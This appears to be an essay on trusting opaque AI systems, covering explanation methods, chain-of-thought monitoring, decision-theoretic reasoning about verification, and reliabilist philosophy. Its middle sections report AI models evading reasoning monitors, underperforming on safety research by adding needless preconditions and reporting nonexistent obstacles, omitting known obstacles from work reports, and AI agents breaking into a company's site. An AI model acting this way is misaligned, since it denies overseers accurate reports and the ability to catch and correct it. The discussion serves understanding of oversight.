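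It is hard to tell when a method has simplified too much, because usually nobody has the true explanation to compare it with. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose two tests of consistency instead. They call one explanation method robustness. It applies to a single method, which should give similar explanations of similar cases and different explanations of different ones. If z₁ and z₂ are two cases (each an input with its output) and X(z) is the method's explanation of z, then:

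- if the distance between z₁ and z₂ is less than ε, the distance between X(z₁) and X(z₂) should be less than δ;
- if the distance between z₁ and z₂ is more than ε′, the distance between X(z₁) and X(z₂) should be more than δ′.

The other test, explanatory robustness, compares methods with the same aim. SHAP and LIME should give matching explanations of why a bank refused Steve, once their results are in a comparable form, but their explanations should not match when they explain different cases. The researcher decides how closely explanations must match, based on the context. Schuster and Boge allow some exceptions, since two quite different applicants may both have missed payments in March.

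Agreement between explanation methods is not enough unless each method has also been tested. Suppose two methods always highlight the middle of an X-ray. They will agree about every patient, but the doctor will learn nothing about the program from either. Real saliency maps have a similar problem. When researchers compared maps for trained networks with maps for networks that still had random settings, most kinds of map looked strikingly alike. A map that looks the same whether or not the network has been trained cannot show what the network has learned.

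Schuster and Boge report other failures. Adding the same constant to all of an input's values changed several kinds of saliency map but not the network's prediction. In an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, the maps for two very different predictions were nearly identical. In some studies, SHAP and LIME rarely agreed.

Schuster and Boge accept that passing both tests would not prove an explanation true. SHAP and LIME, for instance, both work by varying a case's inputs, so they could share an error. Schuster and Boge leave future experiments to test whether robust explanations are usually correct.

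A true explanation might also fail these tests. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who earns less than £30,000, and anyone else who has missed a payment. Two almost identical applicants have each missed one payment, but one earns £29,999 and the other £30,001. The bank refuses both, the first for his income and the second for her missed payment. A method that explained both cases correctly would fail the requirement that similar cases have similar explanations. Schuster and Boge could reply that the two cases are not really similar, but only someone who already knew how the bank decides could tell. The tests therefore seem most useful as a warning. If a method fails them often, there should be a good reason, and most of the failures that Schuster and Boge describe don't seem to have one.

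### Self-explanation

A user can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, without using a separate explanation method. People often answer such questions about themselves, and are sometimes wrong. In a study published in 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the rightmost pair several times as often as the leftmost. None of them mentioned position when they gave their reasons, and almost all denied that it could have mattered.

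The shoppers gave reasons that might lead anyone to choose a pair of stockings, and they probably believed them. Nisbett and Wilson could see from the pattern of choices that many shoppers must have chosen because of position, but they could not tell which ones.

Researchers at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, ran a comparable experiment in 2025 on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked the models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so a faithful account of the reasoning would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In most cases, then, someone who read the reasoning would have found a plausible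 argument for the answer but no sign that the hint had influenced it.

In another 2025 study, Anthropic researchers looked inside a smaller Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, write down the 5, and carry the 1. This method justifies the answer, since anyone who follows it will get 95, but it appears to be false as an explanation of how the model got there. The model probably learned to describe addition from human writing and learned to do addition separately. The researchers' picture of the network is also a simplification, but they could test it by intervening in the network, which a user who has only the model's answer cannot do.

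### Why incomplete reasoning is still useful

The description of carrying the 1 came after the sum, whereas a model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before it answers. The model works from what it has already written, so this text can help produce the answer. Similarly, a person can add 36 and 59 in her head but will probably need paper to multiply two eight-digit numbers, and someone reading over her shoulder can then follow much of what she does.

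Catching misconduct also requires much less than a full explanation. If a detective finds a note in a burglar's pocket listing which window to try and when the family will be out, the note is excellent evidence even though it doesn't explain why the burglar chose that house. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, recommends monitoring models' reasoning for a similar reason. It grants that some misbehaviour will escape notice and that future development may make the method less useful.

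An incomplete record of a model's reasoning can help show that the model sometimes breaks a rule, even if it is weak evidence that any single run was clean. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of its runs, and its reasoning reveals the violation in a quarter of those runs and never wrongly indicates one. After ten violations, a monitor has about a 94% chance of having caught at least one (1 − 0.75¹⁰), which may be enough for the developers to start an investigation. But if the reasoning in a single run looks innocent, the probability that the model broke the rule in that run falls only from 5% to about 3.8%. The 94% figure also assumes that each omission is independent of the others. If the model always leaves out the same kind of violation, reading more runs will not reveal it.

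Investigators' experience supports this use of written reasoning. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts AI models. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an outside investigation, said the investigation would have been much harder without the agents' written reasoning.

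OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) had already reported that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer reasoning typically revealed more. Some of its tests, like Anthropic's hints, change something in the question and check whether the reasoning reflects the change. Others check whether the reasoning shows signs of something the model has demonstrably done, such as carrying out a secret side task.

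These tests have their own errors. *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability is still an open problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that it is often hard to tell from a model's output alone whether the model misbehaved. Researchers rely on rules of thumb and sometimes mislabel cases, which makes their estimates of monitorability less reliable.

### Keeping reasoning readable

A model's written reasoning may become less revealing if developers grade it during training. Suppose a developer penalizes a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating. The model might stop cheating, or it might only stop mentioning it, in which case the developer would lose a good source of evidence. OpenAI therefore tries not to grade reasoning during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores. It disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several models, including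 GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

The case against grading reasoning is not conclusive. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that rewarding a model for good steps in its reasoning might make it safer, and that this could be worth some loss of monitorability. The trade-off is hard to judge, because reduced monitorability also makes it harder to confirm that the model's behaviour has improved.

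Reasoning that is easier to monitor can also cost more to produce. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but uses more computing power overall. A company that answers millions of questions a day will be tempted to save money by using the larger model. The paper also found that asking a model follow-up questions and giving the monitor its further reasoning made the model easier to monitor.

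### GPT-6 Astra

Early in 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". A March study by researchers at OpenAI and several universities gave this some support. The researchers asked 13 models to change their reasoning in specified ways, for example by avoiding a particular word while solving a problem. A model that can do this on request might also be able to keep evidence out of its reasoning.

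Most of the models were very bad at controlling what appeared in their reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes how GPT-5.2, which was supposed to avoid the term "XOR", used it, remarked on its mistake, and then used it four more times. Two news reports give the lowest score as 0.1% but disagree about the highest. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* gives about 15.4%, and The Decoder gives 36.1%.

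GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was much better at following such instructions. On reasoning of similar length, it did so in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and that its reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. When OpenAI's testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without detection and sometimes got past the company's monitors on sabotage tasks. The testers found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. The Stack quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra's reasoning tends to be shorter and often leaves out or weakens the evidence a monitor needs.

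OpenAI stresses that most of these findings come from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection. Its other tests suggest that Astra is better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but Astra could also receive fewer flags if it misbehaved just as often and left less evidence. If each model misbehaved in 100 tasks, and a monitor caught 60 of Sol's violations but only 30 of Astra's, Astra would get half as many flags without behaving any better. How much this affects OpenAI's figure depends on how much its monitor relied on written reasoning rather than actions.

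In some of OpenAI's later tests, models that were better at changing their reasoning on request were no better at evading monitors, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a study of models from GPT-5 to Astra. OpenAI's researchers therefore treat this ability as an indirect sign of risk, not proof of deception.

Reports differ about the cause of the decline. According to The Stack, OpenAI was confident in September that changes to Astra's architecture had not caused it, and linked it to the model's growing ability to do tasks without writing out the steps. The later study lists architecture as one influence, along with training methods and the wish to save computing power. The two accounts may be compatible, since the first concerns the change from Sol to Astra and the second covers a whole series of models. If Astra writes less mainly because it needs fewer written steps, the problem will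 probably grow as models improve, even without any deliberate concealment.

### When the reasoning explains only part of the behaviour

On 4 November 2026, OpenAI published a study of Astra that shows both the value and the limits of written reasoning. In August, some OpenAI researchers had noticed that Astra made oddly little progress when helping with safety research. It added unnecessary preconditions, dropped approaches that worked, or reported technical obstacles that did not exist. The Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (IT之家) describes how the company tested this.

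OpenAI prepared pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content, changing only names, comments and documentation so that one task in each pair looked like research on AI safety and the other like research on making AI more capable. It then scored the work against a list of items that Astra could not see. Astra completed 16% of the items in the capability version and 10% in the safety version. GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well in both.

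The researchers then looked for the reason in Astra's written reasoning:

| Cases left out | Remaining gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those whose reasoning stated an intention to hold back secretly | 4.7 |
| Also those whose reasoning showed any ethical concern, even a brief one | 0.75 |

Stated plans to hold back explain very little of the gap, but most of it disappeared when OpenAI excluded every case whose reasoning included a passing ethical worry. This does not prove that the worries caused the poor work, since they may be more common in tasks that Astra finds difficult for some other reason. OpenAI thinks excessive caution is the most likely explanation and found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research, but it cannot rule out motives that did not appear in the reasoning.

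OpenAI established the gap by comparing the work on matched tasks, without relying on the reasoning, just as Nisbett and Wilson learned about the effect of position from the shoppers' choices. The reasoning then helped narrow down the possible causes. This seems a sensible division of labour that would still work if the reasoning became less revealing, although finding the cause would take longer.

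Later models have not reversed the trend. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to its safety report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading reasoning monitors in some tests. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Users may notice these omissions sooner than the evasion, because such a report is often the only account of a long task that they read. Mowshowitz thinks monitors that see both the model's actions and its reasoning can still catch some attempts at sabotage, but he expects reading the reasoning to lose much of its value where it matters most.

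### Believing a self-explanation

The loan applicant had to trust the bank somewhat before its explanation could increase his trust. Evidence from a separate source can remove the need for this prior trust. Suppose the friend who promised to ring at six doesn't ring, and later tells the woman that his phone had died. Even if she had begun to doubt him, she may believe this if his sister also tried and failed to reach him that night.

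The same circularity arises when a program explains itself. A doctor who doubts a program's diagnosis has as much reason to doubt its explanation, since both come from the same source. She could ask the program whether the explanation is honest, but she would have the same reason to doubt its answer. She could have a second program check the reasoning, but then she would have to trust that program, which may have been built by the same company and miss the same errors.

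Asking a model follow-up questions seems to help a little, much as a barrister may catch a witness in a contradiction with only his words to go on. But cross-examination works less well on a witness who is good at keeping his story consistent, and Astra's control over its reasoning suggests that models are getting better at this.

Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's explanations independently, by adding a hint and seeing the answer change, or by tracing the sum through the network. OpenAI compared Astra's work on matched tasks. When checks like these show that a model's accounts of itself are usually accurate on one kind of task, a user has some reason to believe its next account of a similar task. Until then, she can use the account to decide what to check, but it gives her no reason to trust the program that wrote it. Most people who read a program's explanation of itself cannot run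 such checks.

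## Why trust matters most where a system cannot be checked

Someone who cannot check a program's account of itself still has to decide whether to act on its answer. Trust seems to matter most in her position, but this could mean that trust is most needed there, most beneficial, or most justified. Suppose a climber has to cross a gully at night with only one rope and cannot see whether it is frayed. She badly needs the rope to hold and would benefit greatly if it did, but neither fact makes the rope any stronger.

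Three premises support the claim that trust is most needed where a system cannot be checked. When checking is easy, people have little need for trust. Some systems are worth depending on even though nobody can check them, or check them in time. And when someone has to choose without checking, her choice depends on how trustworthy she judges the other party to be. The same premises show that trust is most valuable in these cases only if the other party is reliable enough and the dependence is worthwhile. They do not support the claim that trust is most justified there.

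### Between knowledge and ignorance

The German sociologist Georg Simmel (1906) argued in *The Sociology of Secrecy and of Secret Societies* that trusting a person requires knowing something about him, but that knowing everything would make trust unnecessary. How much one needs to know depends on the situation. A merchant who sells a man grain needs to know only that he can pay. Before making the same man a partner, the merchant wants to know about his morals, his company and his appetite for risk.

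So the need for trust doesn't simply grow as knowledge shrinks. A patient under anaesthetic can't check what his surgeon is doing, but he may know a good deal about her training and results. His position calls for trust because he has that knowledge but can't check her work, whereas a patient who knew nothing about his surgeon would be gambling.

Simmel thought modern people are in the patient's position far more often than their ancestors were. Someone who lived on what his own village produced could see for himself most of what his life depended on. Modern people depend on countless things they could never trace and verify, and scientists depend on one another's results in the same way. Simmel called modern life a "credit-economy" in much more than the financial sense.

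Niklas Luhmann, another German sociologist, argued in a book first published in 1968 that trust reduces complexity for people who live like this. Parents who go out to see a film could imagine many things going wrong at home. If they trust the babysitter, they stop preparing for most of them and can follow the film. Luhmann (2000) adds in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* that the parents could have avoided the risk only by staying in and giving up their evening out.

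Parents find out how a babysitter did when they get home, which is too late to help them decide whether to leave their child with the babysitter. As Dasgupta remarks, trust comes before one can monitor what others do. In other cases the evidence exists, but the person who needs it cannot use it.

The philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists did perhaps 50 years' worth of work between them to collect the data, and teams then searched more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. No one could have done the experiment alone, and many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper, so they had to take one another's word.

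Hardwig concluded that a layman can have good reason to believe something without having any of the evidence for it. He needs good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons, and this can be enough even if he could not understand them. Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, later tried to work out how such belief could amount to knowledge. Hardwig also thought that people who insist on judging everything for themselves end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. But a layman who has no way of finding out who the experts are cannot rationally defer to anyone, which is Simmel's point about complete ignorance.

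### What a check leaves for trust to decide

Suppose an importer who reads no Japanese receives an offer from a supplier in Osaka, and a program translates it for her. If she accepts and the translation is right, she gains 10, in hundreds of pounds. If it is wrong, she is left with goods she cannot sell and loses 90. If she turns the offer down, she gets 0. For a fee of c, a human translator will check the text and catch every error. Let p be the probability that the program's translation is right. Her expected returns are:

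- 10p − 90(1 − p), or 100p − 90, if she accepts without a check;
- 10p − c, if she pays for the check and accepts only when the translation is right;
- 0, if she turns the offer down.

With a fee of 1, paying for the check is best for every p from 0.10 to about 0.989. Below 0.10 the program is right too rarely to be worth checking, and above 0.989 the errors cost less on average than the fee. If one friend tells her the program is right 60% of the time and another says 95%, she should pay for the check whichever friend she believes.

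Now suppose the offer expires tonight and no translator is free. She can only accept or refuse, so her choice depends on how reliable she thinks the program is. Accepting is better only if p is above 0.90. If she believes the friend who said 95%, she should accept, with an expected gain of 5, but if she believes the other friend, she should refuse, because accepting would lose her 30 on average.

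One way to measure her need is by how much knowing p would be worth to her. Suppose she thinks the program is equally likely to be right 99% of the time or 75% of the time. Without a translator she would refuse, since the average, 87%, is below the threshold. If she knew the true figure, she would accept at 99% and gain 9, so the information is worth 4.5 to her in advance. If she could hire a translator for 1, she would do so anyway, and knowing the true figure would only save her the fee if it was 99%. The information would then be worth 0.05, one-ninetieth as much.

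Few real checks are so cheap. In general, checking is best when p lies between c/G and 1 − c/L, where G is the gain from a right output and L the loss from a wrong one. The range shrinks as the fee rises:

| Cost of a full check | Checking is best when p is between |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 and 0.989 |
| 5 | 0.50 and 0.944 |
| 8 | 0.80 and 0.911 |
| 9 or more | never |

Once a check costs 9, having the option to check is of no practical use to her. In practice, then, "cannot check" includes many cases in which someone could check but checking would cost too much.

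Trust also matters a lot when a check is available but unreliable. The importer might ask her nephew, who has studied Japanese for a year and charges her 1. If he catches half the program's errors and wrongly rejects a fifth of its good translations, her expected return from consulting him is 53p − 46, and he is the best choice only when p is between about 0.87 and 0.94. Hardwig had a similar worry about patients who read up on their symptoms and then diagnose themselves.

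Trust can be worth much more when nobody can check the program, provided that the program is good enough. In the same example, if a full check by the translator costs 1, relying on the program without it saves the importer at most 1. If there is no translator, relying on a program that is right 99% of the time earns her 9 on average, instead of nothing. But if the program is right only 80% of the time, relying on it loses her 10 on average. Trust would also be worth little if the offer involved only a small amount of money.

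None of this raises p. The program does not become more accurate when the translator goes home, and the importer's need for a good translation is not evidence that she has one. If anything, she is less able to judge the program, because each checked translation would have taught her something about how often it is right. Without checks on the current output, she has to estimate p from other evidence, such as tests and past results.

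### Lowering the loss

When she cannot check, the threshold is L/(G + L), so she can also make reliance reasonable by reducing L, the cost of an error. If she can return the wrong goods and pay only 15 for shipping, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 15/25, or 0.60. She could then reasonably accept offers she should have refused before, even though she trusts the program no more than she did.

Insurance works similarly. If a policy costs 1 and pays out 60 after a mistranslation, she gains 9 when the translation is right and loses 31 when it is wrong, so the threshold falls to 31/40, or 0.775. But the insurer avoids losing money on that policy only if the program is wrong at most once in 60 times, and if it is that reliable, she could have accepted the translation uninsured. If the program is wrong a fifth of the time, a fair premium would be 12, and she would lose 10 on average with or without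 the policy. At a fair price, insurance helps mainly if a loss of 90 would ruin her. A low premium may still be evidence that the program is reliable, since a competent insurer probably knows how often such programs fail.

Refunds and insurance also protect only the people they cover. After a fatal mistake, a hospital's insurance may compensate the family, but it cannot undo the patient's death.

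Luhmann holds that trust is possible only where the possible damage may exceed the advantage a person seeks, and that otherwise she is simply calculating. This contrast seems too sharp, because the importer can calculate just as well when she stands to lose 90. But he is right that a large loss requires more trust, since the threshold rises above one half only when the loss is greater than the gain.

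### Checks, and systems that need fewer of them

The importer has to trust her translator too, because no check removes the need for trust altogether. Hardwig points out that someone who checks one expert by asking another now relies on the second expert too. Coliva borrows Wittgenstein's idea of "hinges", the certainties on which all inquiry depends, and argues that people acquire even these through a basic form of trust.

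It can still greatly reduce the need. The translator has worked for the importer for years, and other clients recommend him. He learned Japanese from people and books, so he is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the program. The importer now has to trust a translator she can judge fairly well instead of a program she can hardly judge.

In 2019 Cynthia Rudin argued that, for high-stakes decisions, people should use models that anyone can interpret instead of explaining opaque models after the fact. She argued that this does not usually mean giving up accuracy, because many different models often fit the data about equally well, and some of them are probably simple. Her best-known example is a set of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and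 for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. These rules were about as accurate as COMPAS on the same data.

The argument is strong for decisions of this kind, which depend on a short table of facts about each person. It would require a court that prefers a secret formula to show that the formula predicts better. The argument does not yet help the importer, because as of late 2026 nobody seems to have built a model that people can read like Rudin's rules and that translates nearly as well as a large neural network. Researchers mostly try to interpret such networks after training, and they disagree about how much progress they have made, as in the dispute over Cammarata's neurons.

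Even when simple rules work, people must still take some things on trust. A defendant who reads the rules can see that they count his age and sex, and he may object to that, but he cannot tell from the rules whether their predictions come true. He still depends on whoever measured their accuracy.

### Whether reliance is enough

The importer's calculation doesn't involve goodwill, commitment or betrayal. She could make the same calculation about a thermostat, so perhaps she needs only a good estimate of reliability, and the word "trust" adds nothing. This seems right for many machines. An X-ray program, for example, reads a scan equally well whether or not a doctor looks at the result.

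People are different, because they often know whether anyone will check. Suppose one builder does sound work 99% of the time when he expects an inspection and 80% of the time when he doesn't, while a more conscientious builder does sound work 95% of the time either way. If an inspector is coming, the first builder is slightly better. If the plasterers will close up the wall before anyone looks, and the stakes are like the importer's, only the second is good enough. To tell them apart, the owner has to know something about their motives. Knowing about willingness therefore matters most where nobody can check, since both builders do sound work at least 95% of the time when they expect an inspection.

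Simmel thought that only human beings change what they do because others may understand or misunderstand them. Some AI systems may now be partial exceptions. When OpenAI's testers told GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes got past the company's monitors. This means that such a system's good behaviour under observation may not carry over to work that nobody observes, whereas a thermostat's would. It doesn't show whether Astra has goodwill. But whether the user calls her attitude trust or reliance, she has to consider how the system might behave unobserved as well as how capable it is.

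She also has to consider that the company knows what its customers can check, and so may put more effort into polishing a report than into the accuracy of figures that few readers will verify.

### Dependence without a choice

For Luhmann, trust involves a choice. When people see no alternative, he calls their expectation "confidence". Someone out for a Sunday walk is confident that cars will not leave the road and hit him. He ignores the possibility partly because it is rare and partly because he doesn't know what else to do. People blame something outside themselves when their confidence is disappointed, but regret their own decision if they had chosen to trust.

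Scientific American's *How Can We Trust AI If We Don’t Know How It Works* describes a US Defense Department requirement that a human be "in the loop", so that the system only recommends and a person acts, or "on the loop", so that a person can interrupt the system. The essay suggests that neither arrangement is likely to last. It predicts that AI systems nested inside one another will decide too quickly for anyone to step in, and that at that point "there will be no option other than to trust AI."

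Luhmann would not call this trust, and the importer's case supports him. If she could not refuse the offer, she would accept it whether she thought the program was right 95% of the time or 30%. Her estimate would no longer affect what she does, just as it hardly did when a translator was cheap, but the outcome would now depend entirely on the program. So the claim that people most need trust where they cannot check holds only if they can still refuse.

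Usually somebody can choose whether to rely on a system, even if the person it affects cannot. A patient who arrives unconscious has no say in whether the hospital uses a sepsis program, but the managers who bought it did, and they needed to judge it well because he would be unable to. People can also regain a choice. Luhmann suggests that elections turn some political confidence into trust, because voters can pick someone else, and that this trust turns back into mere confidence when people decide that their votes change nothing. If the essay is right about where AI is heading, the judgement that matters most is the one people make before they hand over control of an electricity grid, while they can still refuse.

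### The danger

Trust can also do the most harm where nobody can check. With a program that is right 80% of the time, the importer loses an average of 10 on each offer she accepts unchecked. If she had a translator to check, the same program would earn her an average of 7. Simmel thought lying had become more destructive because modern life rests on so much that nobody verifies, whereas people in a small community could see through many lies or survive them.

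The harm may also stay hidden. Barbalet (2006) notes in *Trust and its Consequences* that people can learn whether they were wrong to trust only after they have trusted. The importer learns when the crates arrive, but a patient who takes a slightly wrong dose for years may never learn that it was wrong.

A record of good conduct can also mislead. *Trust as a Commodity* (Dasgupta, 1988) treats reputation as an asset people invest in, and shows that honest and dishonest people may both invest in it and behave honestly, for different reasons. A supplier who has filled forty small orders correctly may be honest, or he may be building trust so that he can cheat on a large order.

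All this is a good reason to refuse trust when one can't tell how reliable the other party is. It is consistent with the claim that trust is most needed where checking is impossible, because the need and the danger both come from the fact that no one will catch an error. That makes it important to judge well beforehand, and it makes a misjudgement very harmful. But the danger is a strong objection to inferring that we are right to trust a system because we have to.

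### Trust beyond the evidence

Some philosophers think trust properly goes beyond the evidence. Victoria McGeer, in a 2008 paper on trust and hope, calls trust "substantial" when the truster judges someone more favourably than the evidence supports and declines to keep weighing that evidence coolly. *The Nature of Trust* (2001), which builds on Simmel, describes a related step called suspension, in which the truster sets aside what she can't know and temporarily treats what she does know as certain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Judith Baker's example of a person who keeps trusting a friend despite evidence of his guilt.

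McGeer has in mind therapeutic trust, like the trust parents show when they lend their teenager the car. She thinks this trust can be reasonable because the parents' hope may help the teenager live up to it.

Pamela Hieronymi, also writing in 2008, was much stricter. She argued that the usefulness of trusting someone is no reason to believe he is trustworthy. The more a person's trust rests on its usefulness, the less it is full trust. A woman who lends £100 to a relative who has never repaid a debt may be hopeful, and may have good reasons to keep the peace in the family, but it would be odd to say that she trusts him to pay it back.

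The importer's figures show what each of them gets right. If she needs the business badly, so that a successful deal is worth 30 to her instead of 10, the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.75. She then has a better reason to act on the translation, but no better reason to think it is right, because p has not changed. Hieronymi's objection therefore defeats any argument that trust is justified because it is needed.

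The parents' case is different if their trust changes what their son does. Perhaps he would bring the car back undamaged 85% of the time if they lent it grudgingly, and 92% of the time if he felt that they trusted him. Trusting him would then raise p. Hieronymi could accept this, provided the parents have some reason to think he will respond that way, such as how he behaved when they first left him alone in the house. If they lend him the car out of hope alone, McGeer may well be right that they are entitled to take the risk, but they would still be wrong to tell the neighbours that he is a safe driver.

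The parents' reason does not apply to the importer, because trusting her program will not make it translate the next offer any better. The company that made it might work harder to deserve its customers' trust, but it might also spend less on testing once they stop complaining.

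## Testing and track record as grounds for trust

The importer who cannot check tonight's translation can still ask how the program did on earlier ones. If a translator checked some of those and found no mistakes, she has a reason to rely on tonight's and accept the offer, even if nobody knows how the program translates. That reason is stronger the more texts the translator checked and the more closely they resembled tonight's.

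### Computational reliabilism

Scientists are in a similar position with computer simulations, which take far more steps than anyone could follow. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, argue that scientists can still be justified in believing the results. They build on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's process reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman compares such a process to a good espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, whereas a good cup from a bad machine is luck. On Durán and Formanek's view, called computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing the results of a reliable simulation whether or not they can follow its workings.

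*Beyond transparency* (2025) extends the view to algorithms in general and says that a person is justified in believing an output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. The "only if" seems too strong. If the importer's program is unreliable but her translator has confirmed tonight's text, she is still justified in believing it.

On Goldman's theory, a person can be justified in a belief without knowing that the process that produced it is reliable. Durán and Formanek add that a researcher who says a procedure shows her simulation to be reliable must also have reasons to trust that procedure. In their example, a simulation of neighbourhood segregation begins by placing households at random. If the random number generator is faulty, nobody should believe the results, even if the rest of the simulation is sound. The justification therefore depends on a chain of reliable processes,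 and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

Durán and Pozzi argue that transparency faces a similar regress, since a program that explains another may itself need explaining. The reliabilist's regress seems less troublesome, because a researcher can test a random-number generator by itself but rarely has a true explanation to test the explaining program against.

Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. The first is verification and validation. Verification means checking that the computer correctly solves the scientists' equations, and validation means checking that the results match the world. An epidemic simulation with flawless code would pass verification but fail validation if its makers had wrongly assumed that children never catch the disease.

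Robustness analysis means building several different models and looking for results they share. In 2010, Marco Ajelli and colleagues simulated a flu epidemic in Italy with two models, one that represented individual people and one that divided the map into cells linked by travel. The models agreed closely on when the epidemic would peak, but the second predicted that 5% to 10% more of the population would be infected, because it assumed that everyone in a cell mixes evenly. Durán and Formanek think the agreement is good reason to believe the timing. It is some reason, but both models used the same starting conditions, and if those were wrong, both could have given the same wrong date for the peak.

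A history of use is evidence too, since programmers learn which techniques have worked and which have failed. Durán and Formanek warn that a technique with a good history in one field may be unreliable in a very different one. Finally, experts choose a simulation's assumptions and judge whether its results are plausible. An expert here can be someone who knows the physics but has never seen the code, or a programmer who knows little physics. Expert opinion is weak evidence by itself because it can be idiosyncratic, and verification is stronger because it rests on mathematics. But climate scientists have to rely on expert opinion more than most, since they have too little data to validate their models fully.

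Nobody has a scale for combining these sources. Durán and Pozzi sort them into technical performance, scientific practice and debate in the wider community. They use "the tyranny of the few" to describe a related problem: when only one or two indicators are available, each influences the verdict more than it should. They illustrate the value of debate with baricitinib, an arthritis drug that an AI system identified as a possible treatment for Covid-19. Other researchers objected that it raised the risk of herpes infections in some patients, and the team behind the system then advised caution with those patients.

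The indicators can also conflict. In 2016, two researchers reported that a neural network could distinguish criminals from other people with high accuracy by their faces. A computational reliabilist can still call the network unreliable, because experts have no reason to think that the shape of a face indicates criminality. Experts can be wrong, and a test result might show that they are, but their doubts were a good reason to examine the test. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who study misleading uses of data, suspected that the network had learned to detect smiles, which were more common in the photographs of people without convictions.

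### The argument from medicine

In 2021 Durán and Karin Jongsma applied computational reliabilism to medicine. They argued that a doctor can be justified in trusting the dose of chemotherapy that a program recommends if the program is reliable. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) quotes them as saying that their own solution to opacity "makes no attempts to solve it". A defence of the same view, summarised in *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, adds that doctors should not follow even a reliable program blindly, because acting on a recommendation may require stronger evidence than believing it. This is plausible in the importer's case, since she could reasonably believe a translation that is probably right and still refuse to stake £9,000 on it.

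Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has always relied partly on track record. Doctors often know that a treatment works without knowing why, as with paracetamol. They prescribed aspirin on the evidence of its effects for more than seventy years. Bayer began selling it in 1899, and the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 that it stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and fever. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings* reports a similar argument, that uncertainty is normal in medicine and opaque AI is therefore less new than it seems. London concluded that where people understand the underlying causes poorly, it is a mistake to prefer an explainable program to a more accurate one, because that preference would lead to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.

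His argument refutes the view that ignorance of a mechanism always rules out warranted trust, but it doesn't show that all evidence of effects is equally good. For its first fifty years, aspirin had little support from controlled trials, which became common only after the Second World War. People could judge it by experience because they could tell within an hour whether a headache had gone away. Experience is a much poorer guide to rare or delayed harms, including at least one caused by aspirin.

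### How much testing can establish

Suppose a program passes *n* independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *q*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5%:

- (1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05
- *n* × ln(1 − *q*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
- *q* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q* when *q* is small.

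According to the statistical rule of three, a program with a failure rate above 3/*n* has less than a 5% chance of passing all *n* tests.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

These are the highest numbers of failures consistent with the tests, not the expected numbers. The program may never fail, but 1,000 clean tests cannot rule out a failure rate of 3,000 in a million.

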